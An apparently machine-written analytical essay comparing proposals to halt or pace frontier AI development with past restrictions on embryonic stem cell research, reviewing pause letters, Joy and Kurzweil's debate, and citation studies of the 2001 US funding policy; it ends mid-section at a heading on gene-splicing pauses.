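# Halting AI compared with restricting stem cell research, molecular machines and 3D printing

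## What is being compared, and the conclusions people draw

Governments, funders or scientists have restricted, or proposed restricting, embryonic stem cell research, molecular machines and 3D printing. People who disagree about whether anyone could halt AI development cite these technologies, along with nuclear weapons, human cloning and several others, as evidence of what happens when a society tries to hold a technology back. Here, a halt means stopping a defined kind of AI development, such as training systems above a set size, whether companies agree to it or a law requires it. A restriction is broader and includes any rule, funding condition or professional norm that aims to slow, limit or stop a technology.

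An embryonic stem cell comes from an embryo a few days old and can develop into any tissue of the body. Researchers first grew human embryonic stem cells in the laboratory in 1998 and hoped to use them to replace tissue lost to disease. Taking the cells destroys the embryo, which many people consider gravely wrong. In 2001 the US government limited its funding for this research.

The molecular machines in this dispute are "assemblers", which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. They would put individual molecules in place under programmed control and so build almost any product, including more assemblers. Nobody has yet achieved this kind of molecular manufacturing, although living cells are full of molecular machines and chemists have built simple motors and switches of their own. The best-known fear was that self-copying machines would escape and consume the living world, a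 scenario nicknamed "gray goo".

Hobbyists, hospitals and factories use 3D printers, which build solid objects layer by layer from design files. The restrictions discussed here mostly concern guns, because once someone publishes the file for a firearm part, anyone with a suitable printer can make the part at home.

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day. Developers build them using data (mostly text, images and computer code), algorithms (the methods by which a program learns from the data) and computing power, or "compute", which comes from many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. The finished weights are the model, and they fit in a file. Pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities, is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and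 Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). AI resembles uranium in that it depends on a scarce physical object, the chip. It also resembles a printable gun, because algorithms are ideas and weights are easy to copy. Which resemblance matters depends on what a restriction is supposed to stop.

### What "ban" can mean

People use the word "ban" for very different measures. A government may withdraw public funding but leave others free to pay for the work. A moratorium stops the work temporarily, usually until a set date or until a condition is met. Licensing allows the work to be done only by those an authority has approved. Limits on use keep a technology legal but forbid some uses of it. Input controls restrict something the technology needs, as export controls on advanced chips do. A full prohibition forbids everyone from doing the work, indefinitely.

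Evidence about one kind of restriction is often poor evidence about another. If private donors step in after a government stops paying, we learn how funding conditions work, but very little about how a law with prison terms would work. AI is already subject to some of the milder kinds of restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspended two of them for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities to be similar. Those measures governed who could use a finished model. The proposals below differ mainly in whether they would also restrict training.

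### What the AI proposals ask for

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter to all AI laboratories. Its signatories, 31,810 by the Institute's count, wanted the laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Other AI development could continue. The laboratories did not pause, and systems much more powerful than GPT-4 have been on sale for years.

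In October 2025 the same organisation published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. In a poll of US adults released with the statement, 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% would accept it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The proposal is strictly a moratorium with no end date, but the statement does not specify who would decide whether its two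 conditions had been met. If nobody can decide that, the moratorium would work much like a permanent ban.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026). They wrote, as quoted by Fortune, that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, and they left open when the tools should be used to slow development.

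Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He stated explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that by 2026 an extra year or two would be well worth having.

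On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while still calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists what he wants: risk assessments before training, independent tests with government power to block an unsafe model, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. In the terms above, this is licensing plus a very short moratorium that recurs with each model. UA.News reported that within hours OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a much stronger bill, which would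 permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

So a person who says "an AI ban" would or would not work could mean anything from a ten-week wait to a permanent worldwide prohibition. Most of the disagreement over historical cases starts with this ambiguity.

### Joy's essay and Kurzweil's reply

The comparison goes back at least to April 2000, when *Wired* published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as a single problem. He included in robotics machines as intelligent as people, which he thought computing power might make possible by 2030.

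Joy argued that a state had needed rare materials and closely guarded information to build nuclear weapons, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large programmes. The new technologies would need only knowledge, so small groups could use them. Their products could also copy themselves, so the damage from a single accident or attack might have no natural limit. Joy considered defensive shields but rejected them. Drexler had proposed a sort of immune system for the biosphere to protect it against runaway replicators, but Joy thought this shield might itself attack the biosphere. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, which meant choosing not to develop technologies judged too dangerous, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

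Joy cited biological weapons as evidence that a society could give up a technology. The United States unilaterally stopped developing them, and treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. He explained the American decision by arguing that these weapons took enormous effort to create but would then be easy to duplicate. A country that developed them would therefore make it easier for its enemies to get them, so restraint served the national interest even if no other country joined in.

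Joy saw weaknesses in the parallel. He wrote that compliance is harder to verify when forbidden work is harder to tell from legitimate work. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide cleanly into military and commercial uses, so they would need verification on an unprecedented scale. He also wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining and can be copied freely, so that "once they are out, they are out". Joy meant this as a reason to act early, but opponents of restriction conclude from it that acting is pointless.

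The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied in October 2000 with *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted that the dangers were real and attributed the disagreement to "granularity", meaning how broad a range of technology one tries to give up. He thought giving up all technology was neither desirable nor feasible. Giving up a field such as nanotechnology seemed hardly better to him, because miniaturisation was going on everywhere, for many different purposes, and there was no single project to stop. He did support narrow commitments, such as a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against machines that can replicate in the natural environment.

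Two of Kurzweil's objections have lasted. The first is that abandoning a technology means losing its benefits, and he asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that treatments had been cancelled because someone might misuse the same techniques. Second, he argued that broad abandonment would push a technology underground, where development would continue without ethics or regulation and the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on the expertise. He gave no case in which this prediction had come true. It depends on whether hidden work can move at close to the speed of open work, which is plausible for a small biology laboratory but much less so for a project that needs a power station's worth of electricity.

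Amodei's case against a halt has nearly the same two parts, with authoritarian states in the place of terrorists. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, tried to separate them. The worry about authoritarian states seems to apply to a pause that America observes and China does not. That raises the question of whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Mowshowitz presumes that he would not, and asks him to say so. It's a good question to put to anyone who calls a halt impossible, because the answer shows whether they would still oppose a halt if it were possible.

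### Three arguments from history

What people infer from earlier technologies mostly comes down to three arguments. The *futility argument* is the one Kurzweil's heirs tend to make:

1. Attempts to restrict earlier technologies failed.
2. AI has the features that made those attempts fail.
3. Therefore an attempt to restrict AI will fail.

The *precedent argument* has the same shape and the opposite conclusion:

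1. Societies have successfully restricted other valuable technologies.
2. AI has the features that made those restrictions succeed.
3. Therefore societies can restrict AI.

The *false-alarm argument* is about whether a halt is worth wanting at all:

1. Serious people predicted disaster from earlier technologies.
2. The disasters did not come.
3. The fears about AI rest on the same kind of reasoning.
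4. Therefore those fears deserve little weight.

The futility argument is that every serious attempt at restriction will fail, so a few restrictions that held are enough to weaken it. Failures elsewhere do less damage to the precedent argument, which is only that restriction is possible. But that argument doesn't show that a halt is likely. Someone could accept that a halt is possible and still put the chance at one in twenty.

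People usually leave out the second premise in public debate. The Future of Life Institute's letter is a typical example. It states that "Society has hit pause on other technologies" and lists human cloning, human germline modification (inheritable changes to a person's genes), gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous or more transmissible) and eugenics in a note. It does not explain why those pauses held or why the explanation would apply to AI.

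People often support the futility argument with a claim about present incentives rather than history. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among AI's builders that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no single laboratory can slow down alone. This is a strong argument against voluntary restraint by one company, but a very weak one against a rule that binds all of them. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" start from the same premise and conclude that governments should build the means to coordinate. It is unclear whether governments want to. President Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

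Another reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid's *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), is the richest early source for the false-alarm argument. It collects forecasts that failed because the forecaster extended a technical trend and ignored everything around it. In 1940 a physicist expected household uranium to supply heat and light. As late as 1974 nuclear experts predicted some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. By Brown and Duguid's account, Thomas Malthus's reasoning implied that population would grow 256-fold by 2000, but it grew about sixfold.

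These examples show that extrapolation is unreliable, but that isn't enough to support the false-alarm argument. Two of the three were promises, so people overestimated benefits as well as dangers. Extrapolation can also underestimate progress. Brown and Duguid listed natural language processing among the things forever around the next corner, and thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, a judgement that now looks wrong. They also did not think society could ignore the dangers. Their example of a technology that failed to spread across the world was genetically modified food, which protesters, regulators and consumers had slowed. If a warning leads people to act, the absence of a disaster is not evidence that the warning was foolish.

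### When a comparison holds, and what to look for

An argument from analogy draws a conclusion about an unknown case from the features it shares with a known one. Many shared features are irrelevant, such as the fact that stem cell research and AI both attract venture capital and worry bishops. The comparison supports a conclusion only if the shared features caused the outcome in the older case and AI has no other feature that would cancel their effect.

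Joy argued that the United States gave up biological weapons because they were expensive to invent and cheap to copy. Historians often add that they were of little use to a country that already had nuclear weapons. Suppose both reasons are right. AI has a similar cost structure, since training a model is expensive and copying its weights is cheap, but companies and armies want AI very much. The precedent is therefore encouraging if the United States acted mainly because of the costs, and close to worthless if it acted mainly because the weapons were of little use. Judging the precedent requires knowing why the country made its decision, which can't be learned by counting the similarities between AI and biological weapons.

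It also helps to check each case for four outcomes, rather than only asking whether the restriction "worked", since a single restriction can produce all four.

- *Delay*: the technology arrives later than it would have. Measuring this takes a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the restriction, and nobody can observe one directly.
- *Displacement*: the work moves to another country, funder or organisation. The total may barely change, though the people in charge of it do.
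- *Substitution*: researchers reach the same goal by a method that the restriction does not cover. A limit on the size of AI training runs would invite this, since better algorithms can get more from less compute.
- *Leaks*: the forbidden work goes on in secret, or a controlled product gets out. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty on biological weapons and went on developing them.

How bad each outcome is depends on what the restriction was for. A government that stops funding research because its taxpayers object to paying for it has achieved its purpose even if private donors immediately take over. A halt meant to give safety researchers Amodei's extra year or two can still work if some developers continue, provided they stay behind those who stopped. A prohibition meant to ensure that nobody ever builds a superintelligence fails if even one developer evades it and builds one.

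## Embryonic stem cells: what happens when a government withdraws money

The American restriction on embryonic stem cell research was a condition on federal grants. It carried no criminal penalty, and scientists with enough private funding could lawfully do the research anyway. The case is therefore evidence about withdrawing public money, one of the mildest measures that people call a ban. It still deserves close study because people cite it as proof that science gets around restrictions, and because several research groups have measured its effects.

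### From the Dickey–Wicker rider to August 2001

From 1973, federal policy kept government money out of research on human embryos but did not restrict private money (Furman, Murray and Stern, *Growing Stem Cells*, 2012). In 1994 an expert panel recommended that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, start paying for some of this work. The panel picked out thirteen areas, including the isolation of human embryonic stem cells, which nobody had yet achieved (Lauritzen, *Report on the Ethics of Stem Cell Research*, 2004). Congress instead passed the Dickey–Wicker Amendment in 1995. This rider (a clause added to a spending bill) forbids federal money for research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos, and Congress has renewed it every year since. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated the cells in 1998 with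 money from Geron, a biotechnology company.

Cells taken from an embryo can go on dividing for years as a "cell line" that can supply laboratories all over the world. The rider left open whether a federal grant could pay for work on such a line if the embryo had been destroyed with private money. The health department's general counsel concluded in 1999 that it could, because the cells are not embryos. NIH issued guidelines in August 2000 and invited proposals, but George W. Bush became president before it had made any grants, and his administration put the proposals on hold while it reviewed the policy.

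On 9 August 2001, Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines, but not for making new lines or studying any made after that date. Companies, charities and state governments could still fund whatever state law allowed. According to The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates*, which is sympathetic to Bush, he reasoned that "the life or death decision" had already been made for existing lines, so taxpayers could support the research without encouraging anyone to destroy more embryos.

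The government had spoken of some 60 stem cell lines, but Kurzweil, writing for the website Edge while the policy was in force, complained that only a small fraction of them had turned out to be available. *An international gap in human ES cell research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) found that by the end of 2004 scientists had published work on 18 of the lines that NIH listed as approved and available, or 82% of them, which implies that NIH listed about 22. Furman and colleagues point out that few of the older lines were suitable for treating patients, because most laboratories had grown them on layers of mouse cells, which contaminated them.

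Scientists could use newer cell lines if they kept that work apart from anything federally funded. In practice, a researcher who also had federal funding needed a second laboratory, physically and organisationally separate from the first. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* described the effect on Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego, who studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells. Raising private money and fitting out a second laboratory took time and resources from his other work, and he said he was limiting his effort in the field.

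### Why "ban" is the wrong word

No federal law made embryonic stem cell research illegal under George W. Bush, though John Kerry accused him during the 2004 presidential campaign of "a far-reaching ban on stem cell research". The New Atlantis puts this claim first in its list of common misrepresentations. NIH spent $294 million on embryonic stem cell research under the Bush policy, including more than $88 million on over 250 projects in the 2008 fiscal year. These were the field's first federal grants, yet the policy is also commonly mistaken for a ban on federal funding. ITIF (2012), a technology policy think tank, wrote that the 2001 policy "banned the federal funding" of human embryonic stem cell research.

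The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called the policy "nothing more than a ban dressed up as a compromise". He has a point about laboratories that depended on federal grants and had no rich donors, since they had little hope of working on new lines. But the policy was quite different from actual prohibitions at the time. Louisiana outlawed any use or destruction of embryos for research. According to Furman and colleagues, Austria, Ireland and Italy did not let scientists derive stem cell lines or work on existing ones.

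American scientists published more embryonic stem cell research than those of any other country, and they did it legally, with money from outside the federal government. Someone who believes that the United States banned this research will naturally draw the wrong lesson from their output, that bans don't work.

### What happened to American research

Owen-Smith and McCormick made one of the early measurements. They searched a large index of journals for papers published between November 1998 and the end of 2004. Of the 1,392 results, 132 were papers in which scientists had actually used or made human embryonic stem cells. After 2002 a clear gap opened between American and foreign teams. Of 108 papers from 2002 to 2004 that they compared by journal, purely American teams wrote 32, purely foreign teams 53 and mixed teams 23. The American papers appeared in more influential journals on average,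 and American institutions were entering the field at about the same rate as foreign ones. Owen-Smith and McCormick thought the gap was surmountable, but that the United States was falling behind.

The gap was real, but we can't tell from a count like this why it opened. Perhaps foreign laboratories would have caught up anyway, as they were doing in much of science. Furman and colleagues tried to estimate what would have happened without the funding restrictions by comparing embryonic stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. RNA interference also emerged in 1998 with American scientists in the lead, and biologists thought it about as important, but it faced no special funding rule. The researchers took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and about 50 on RNA interference, and counted how often later American and foreign papers cited them each year.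 Almost anyone who built on the early stem cell work would have to cite at least one of the founding papers, so citations were a rough measure of follow-on research.

Their estimate is in essence a ratio of ratios:

(US ÷ foreign citations to the stem cell papers) ÷ (US ÷ foreign citations to the RNA interference papers)

Before 2001 the two fields had spread abroad in much the same way, so the figure starts near 1. If it falls to 0.6, American follow-on work on stem cells is 40% below the level we would expect from RNA interference. The full statistical model also adjusts for the age of each paper, the calendar year and the large differences in how often papers are cited.

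American follow-on research fell 51% short of the expected level in 2001 and 59% short in 2002–2003. The shortfall then shrank to 29% for 2004–2007, and by 2007 it was no longer detectable. The 2002–2003 dip also appeared when the researchers used comparison groups other than RNA interference, so it probably doesn't result from that choice.

The timing of the drop suggests that the policy was not the only cause. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so a decision announced in August 2001 can hardly explain a sharp drop in papers that year. They attribute that drop to the disputed election of 2000 and the hold on grant proposals that followed, and they accept that uncertainty may also have reduced output in later years. They therefore measured the combined effect of the rule and a hostile, unpredictable political climate. Their method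 also misses any research that did not build on the founding papers.

Output at the 25 leading American universities was about 33% below expectation on average, and it recovered almost completely after 2003. At other American institutions it was 46% below and recovered only partially. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, an option most universities didn't have. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell below expectation in 2001 but not afterwards.

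### A finding of no effect, and how it fits

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They collected 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and found that scientists in the United States accounted for 34%. The American share was also 34% in RNA interference, and 29% in other stem cell research, over the same years. They concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research.

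The timing of the papers explains most of the conflict between the two studies. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of their total. The American share for the whole period therefore barely reflects the years when Furman and colleagues found the deepest shortfall. Vakili and colleagues also mention a brief early lag. Together, the two studies suggest a sharp drop for about three years and then a recovery, with little effect remaining by the end of the decade.

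Studies disagree about whether American research lost ground. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) reports that the American contribution stayed at the same high level throughout. *The Race Is On* (DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues, 2012) reports that American publication slowed relative to other countries between 2008 and 2010 and fell in 2010, after the restriction had ended. Because the gap kept widening after the restriction ended, it probably had other causes as well, although new grants take time to produce papers.

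Vakili and colleagues also compared countries with flexible policies to countries with constrained ones, which typically made research on human embryonic stem cells illegal while allowing work on other stem cells. The ten constrained countries produced 28% of papers on other stem cells and 25% of those on RNA interference, but only 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells. Japan's share was 4%, against 9% and 10% in the comparison fields. The sorting involved judgement, and cultural disapproval may have mattered as much as the law. Still, for a decade, scientists in the constrained countries published less than half as many papers on human embryonic stem cells as their strength in neighbouring fields would suggest. American scientists lost only some of their funding, and their output suffered little or not at all over the same period.

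### Fewer new lines

Bush wanted to avoid giving anyone a reason to destroy more embryos, so the number of new cell lines Americans made is closer to his purpose than the total number of papers. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, separated the making of new lines from research on what the cells can become and on medical uses. The United States led the field overall between 1998 and 2008, but in making new lines it "almost lost its competence". Vakili and colleagues described the same finding less dramatically, as a reduction of about 6% relative to the country's performance in the rest of the field, in work that made up less than a tenth of the papers. Whatever its size, the reduction was in the work Bush wanted to limit. But scientists in countries with flexible policies did more of this work, a poor result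 for anyone concerned about the number of embryos destroyed worldwide.

Research also relied heavily on a few old lines. Of the 132 papers that Owen-Smith and McCormick examined, 67% used at least one line from Wisconsin and 52% used only Wisconsin lines. Only 14% used or reported lines that NIH had not approved, and much of that work was done abroad or with foreign partners. Owen-Smith and McCormick worried that so little genetic variety might hold the science back. It is uncertain whether the funding rule caused this dependence, and Löser and colleagues dispute that it did. The Wisconsin lines were the first and easy to get, so many scientists would have chosen them under any policy. But DeRouen and colleagues found that foreign laboratories used a more diverse set of lines, which is what we'd expect if the rule had some influence.

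### Where the work and the money went

All these comparisons set the United States against other countries, which makes it hard to tell whether research was delayed or moved abroad. If American output falls relative to foreign output, the Americans may have slowed down, the foreigners may have sped up, or both. Furman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference after 2001 between worldwide research on stem cells and on RNA interference. There is no clear evidence, then, that the field as a whole slowed, although 16 founding papers are a small sample for detecting a slowdown.

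The evidence for displacement is better. Private money arrived before state money. No good total exists for it, but Furman and colleagues think it roughly matched public funding in the years after 2001. In November 2004 California's voters passed Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research, about ten times what NIH spent on human embryonic stem cells under the Bush policy. Lawsuits held up the programme, and New Jersey became the first state to award research grants, in December 2005. American research began to recover in 2004, too early for Proposition 71 to be the cause. Donors, companies and foreign partners were mostly responsible.

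State money probably changed where the research happened. Vakili and colleagues compared states that began funding in 2005 or 2006, states that began in 2007 or 2008, and states that never did. Publications followed similar trends in all three groups until about 2007, then rose steeply in the early-funding states and fell in those that never funded the research. California ended up with 30% of American papers and Massachusetts with 12%. Both states were already strong in biology, but the timing of the change makes it likely that the grants mattered.

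Vakili and colleagues put state support at $250 million in 2007, nearly three times what NIH spent in the following fiscal year. But Furman and colleagues caution that only a limited part of the money states had approved had become research grants by then. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* claimed that Bush's policy had increased funding worldwide by spurring states, industry and philanthropists to act. That may be right, since it's hard to imagine Californians voting for $3 billion of bonds if the federal government had already been paying. But nobody knows what NIH would have spent without the restrictions, so the claim is a guess.

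Some of the work went abroad. Nearly 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors. Americans worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, against 1.5 times in the comparison fields. Vakili and colleagues also cite interviews in China, India and Brazil, where scientists and officials described the reluctance of the United States and some other countries as an opportunity for their own countries.

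These studies count papers, so none of this evidence can show whether slower research delayed treatments for patients. A three-year lag in basic research might delay a therapy by three years, or it might make no difference if the main obstacle lies in clinical trials.

### Did the restriction produce the substitute?

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned mouse skin cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. In 2007 his group and Thomson's in Wisconsin separately did the same with human cells. Biologists call these cells induced pluripotent stem cells. "Pluripotent" means able to become any tissue in the body. Making them does not destroy an embryo, and a doctor could in principle make them from a patient's own skin, which would reduce the risk of rejection.

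Stem cell research is the best-known example of substitution in the debate about restricting science. People often say that scientists developed an alternative to embryonic stem cells because the government withdrew money. The order of events and some of the politics fit this account. Kurzweil's piece for Edge called for a "crash program" to convert one kind of adult cell directly into another, partly because this would defuse the ethical dispute. In 2007 Bush ordered NIH to pursue alternatives vigorously.

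The details don't support the idea that American restrictions led to Yamanaka's breakthrough. Bush's order came after Yamanaka's result in mice, so it can't have caused it. Yamanaka was also working in Japan, on mouse cells, and the American rule applied to neither. Scientists would have had good reasons to attempt the work even if there had been no restriction. Kurzweil thought that cells with the patient's own DNA would be medically ideal, and he cited American and Norwegian scientists who had already turned human skin cells into immune and nerve cells. The cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1996 had shown that an egg can reset the nucleus of an adult cell to an embryonic state, which made it natural to look for the factors responsible.

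Induced pluripotent stem cells, the substitute for embryonic ones, also depended on embryonic stem cell research. Yamanaka chose his candidate genes largely because they mattered in embryonic stem cells, and scientists judged the new cells by comparing them with embryonic ones. If a government had stopped all embryonic stem cell research, on animal as well as human cells, it might have delayed their development.

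The moral objection is a more plausible cause of the discovery of induced pluripotent stem cells than the funding rule. Yamanaka has said that looking at a human embryo through a microscope made him want to find another way. Many scientists would have felt the same even if Bush had never made his speech. The American restriction probably increased demand for a substitute, and Furman and colleagues think it likely sent some researchers into work on adult and animal cells. But the evidence shows little more than that the restriction came before the discovery.

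### The reversal, the lawsuit and the return of restrictions

President Obama removed the 2001 cut-off date on 9 March 2009. NIH issued new guidelines in July and approved the first lines under them on 2 December. The lines had to come from embryos left over from fertility treatment. The Dickey–Wicker rider remained in force, so the federal government still could not pay for destroying the embryos.

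Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, sued to stop the new policy in *Sherley v. Sebelius*. They argued that research on embryonic stem cells can't be separated from the destruction of the embryos they came from, so the rider forbade funding for both. They could bring the case because the policy gave them more competitors for NIH grants. In August 2010 a federal judge agreed that they were likely to win and ordered NIH to stop funding the research. An appeals court suspended his order within weeks and overturned it in April 2011, holding that the word "research" in the rider was ambiguous and that NIH had read it reasonably. The government won the final appeal in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013. For nearly four years after the policy changed, scientists with federal grants could not be sure of keeping them.

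Restrictions have since returned, starting with fetal tissue, which comes mostly from abortions and which scientists use to study HIV, cancer and human development. The first Trump administration limited federal funding for such work in 2019, and the Biden administration lifted the limits in 2021. In September 2025 NIH decided not to renew 17 projects, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH imposes full ban of aborted fetal tissue in research*. On 22 January 2026 it stopped funding any research that uses tissue from elective abortions, whether in its own laboratories or elsewhere. Tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths remains eligible, as do long-established cell lines, The Independent reported in *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*. The measure is again a condition on federal money, although headlines again called it a ban. Funding had already fallen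 from $115 million in 2018 to $53 million for 77 projects in 2024, according to HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026).

The next day the NIH paused the approval of new embryonic stem cell lines and asked for comments on how to reduce reliance on such cells (NIH, 2026). The 503 lines it had already approved stay eligible for grants, according to AABB's *NIH Pauses New hESC Registry Submissions, Seeks Input on Alternative Biotechnologies* (2026). Like Bush's policy, the pause limits funding to existing lines, but more than twenty times as many lines are available as in 2004.

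NIH's reasons have also changed. Bush talked about the moral claims of the embryo. In its announcement, NIH asks whether induced pluripotent and adult stem cells now work well enough to make embryonic ones unnecessary. These substitutes have become an argument for more restriction, because less would be lost by giving up embryonic cells, even though people usually cite them to show that restriction is pointless.

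Scientists' organisations disagree that withdrawing the money would now do little harm. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) calls continued investment in embryonic stem cells essential, and the American federation of biological societies, FASEB, asked NIH to lift the pause, as Randolph (2026) reports in *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*. In *Public Comment*, written for the anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute, Louttit (2026) instead urged NIH to prohibit all further funding. NIH stopped taking comments on 24 April and does not appear to have announced a decision since.

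### Kurzweil's claim

Kurzweil drew his conclusion in *The technologies that succeed are the technologies that meet human needs*, an interview with Kushan Mitra of the Indian magazine *Business Today*. When Mitra asked whether technological progress could frighten people, particularly politicians, Kurzweil brought up the dispute over embryonic stem cells and said that "science has worked its way around" it. He said that scientists could now add four genes to a person's skin cells to get the equivalent of an embryonic stem cell with that person's own DNA, and that the people who objected to embryonic cells did not object to these.

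This is mostly right as a description of the ethical dispute. The new cells exist, they avoid the destruction of embryos, and most opponents of embryonic stem cell research welcome them. "Equivalent" is too strong, or at least still disputed between NIH and its critics almost twenty years later. Scientists also had help getting around the funding rule. Harvard's donors and California's taxpayers provided much of the money, and in 2009 a new president lifted the restriction.

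The claim is much weaker as support for the futility argument. The best estimate is that a restriction on federal grants reduced American follow-on research by half or more for about three years. Countries with stricter laws had much lower output for a decade. The American rule probably did little to bring about the substitute, so the substitute can't show that restrictions reliably lead to workarounds. Kurzweil didn't claim that they do. He called embryonic stem cells "kind of a special case" and the objection "a very specific issue". People who cite the example as a general law of technology tend to leave out this qualification.

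### What carries over to AI

Withdrawing public money could hurt stem cell science because NIH was the natural funder of such work. But the best universities replaced the money in a few years, since the field was small enough for tens of millions of dollars to make a large difference. Frontier AI is mostly privately funded, so ending government funding for AI research would barely affect the leading companies. The cut would fall on university scientists, some of whom study how to make AI safe, much as Bush's rule fell hardest on institutions without wealthy donors. Nobody who wants a halt proposes cutting research funding. Proposals for a halt are closer to rules against an act itself, such as the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory and the bans on cloning people.

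The purpose of the restriction matters even more. Lauritzen shows that both official bodies and religious opponents treated the moral status of the embryo as the central question. Refusing to fund the research partly meets a moral objection to it, even if the work continues in Singapore. People object to frontier AI mainly because it may be dangerous, and moving dangerous work abroad does not protect the country that gave it up.

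Substitution would also work differently for AI. Induced pluripotent stem cells ended much of the quarrel because they removed what people objected to. If researchers used better algorithms to get around a limit on AI training runs, the resulting system would be just as dangerous. The counterpart to these stem cells would be AI that delivered the medical and economic benefits without the abilities that people fear. Some of the pressure for a halt might then disappear, as it did for stem cells, but the stem cell case gives no reason to expect that such a system would be developed in time.

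In Japan and the other constrained countries, research on human embryonic stem cells stayed well below its expected level, while their scientists did well in neighbouring fields. This gives some encouragement to people who favour a halt, because it is evidence that national restrictions can limit work that scientists very much want to do. But countries with flexible policies produced 54% of the world's papers on these cells over the same years, so the low output in constrained countries isn't evidence that a few countries can stop a technology by themselves.

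## Limits on biological research that have mostly held

The 2001 funding policy left American scientists free to study new embryonic stem cell lines with money from other sources. Four limits in related areas of biology have restricted the research itself, whoever pays for it. In 1974 scientists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different species. Many countries forbid researchers to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, to create a cloned baby, or to start a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo. Known violations are rare, so these limits are some of the best evidence for the precedent argument, though their relevance to AI depends on why people obeyed them.

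### A seven-month pause in gene splicing

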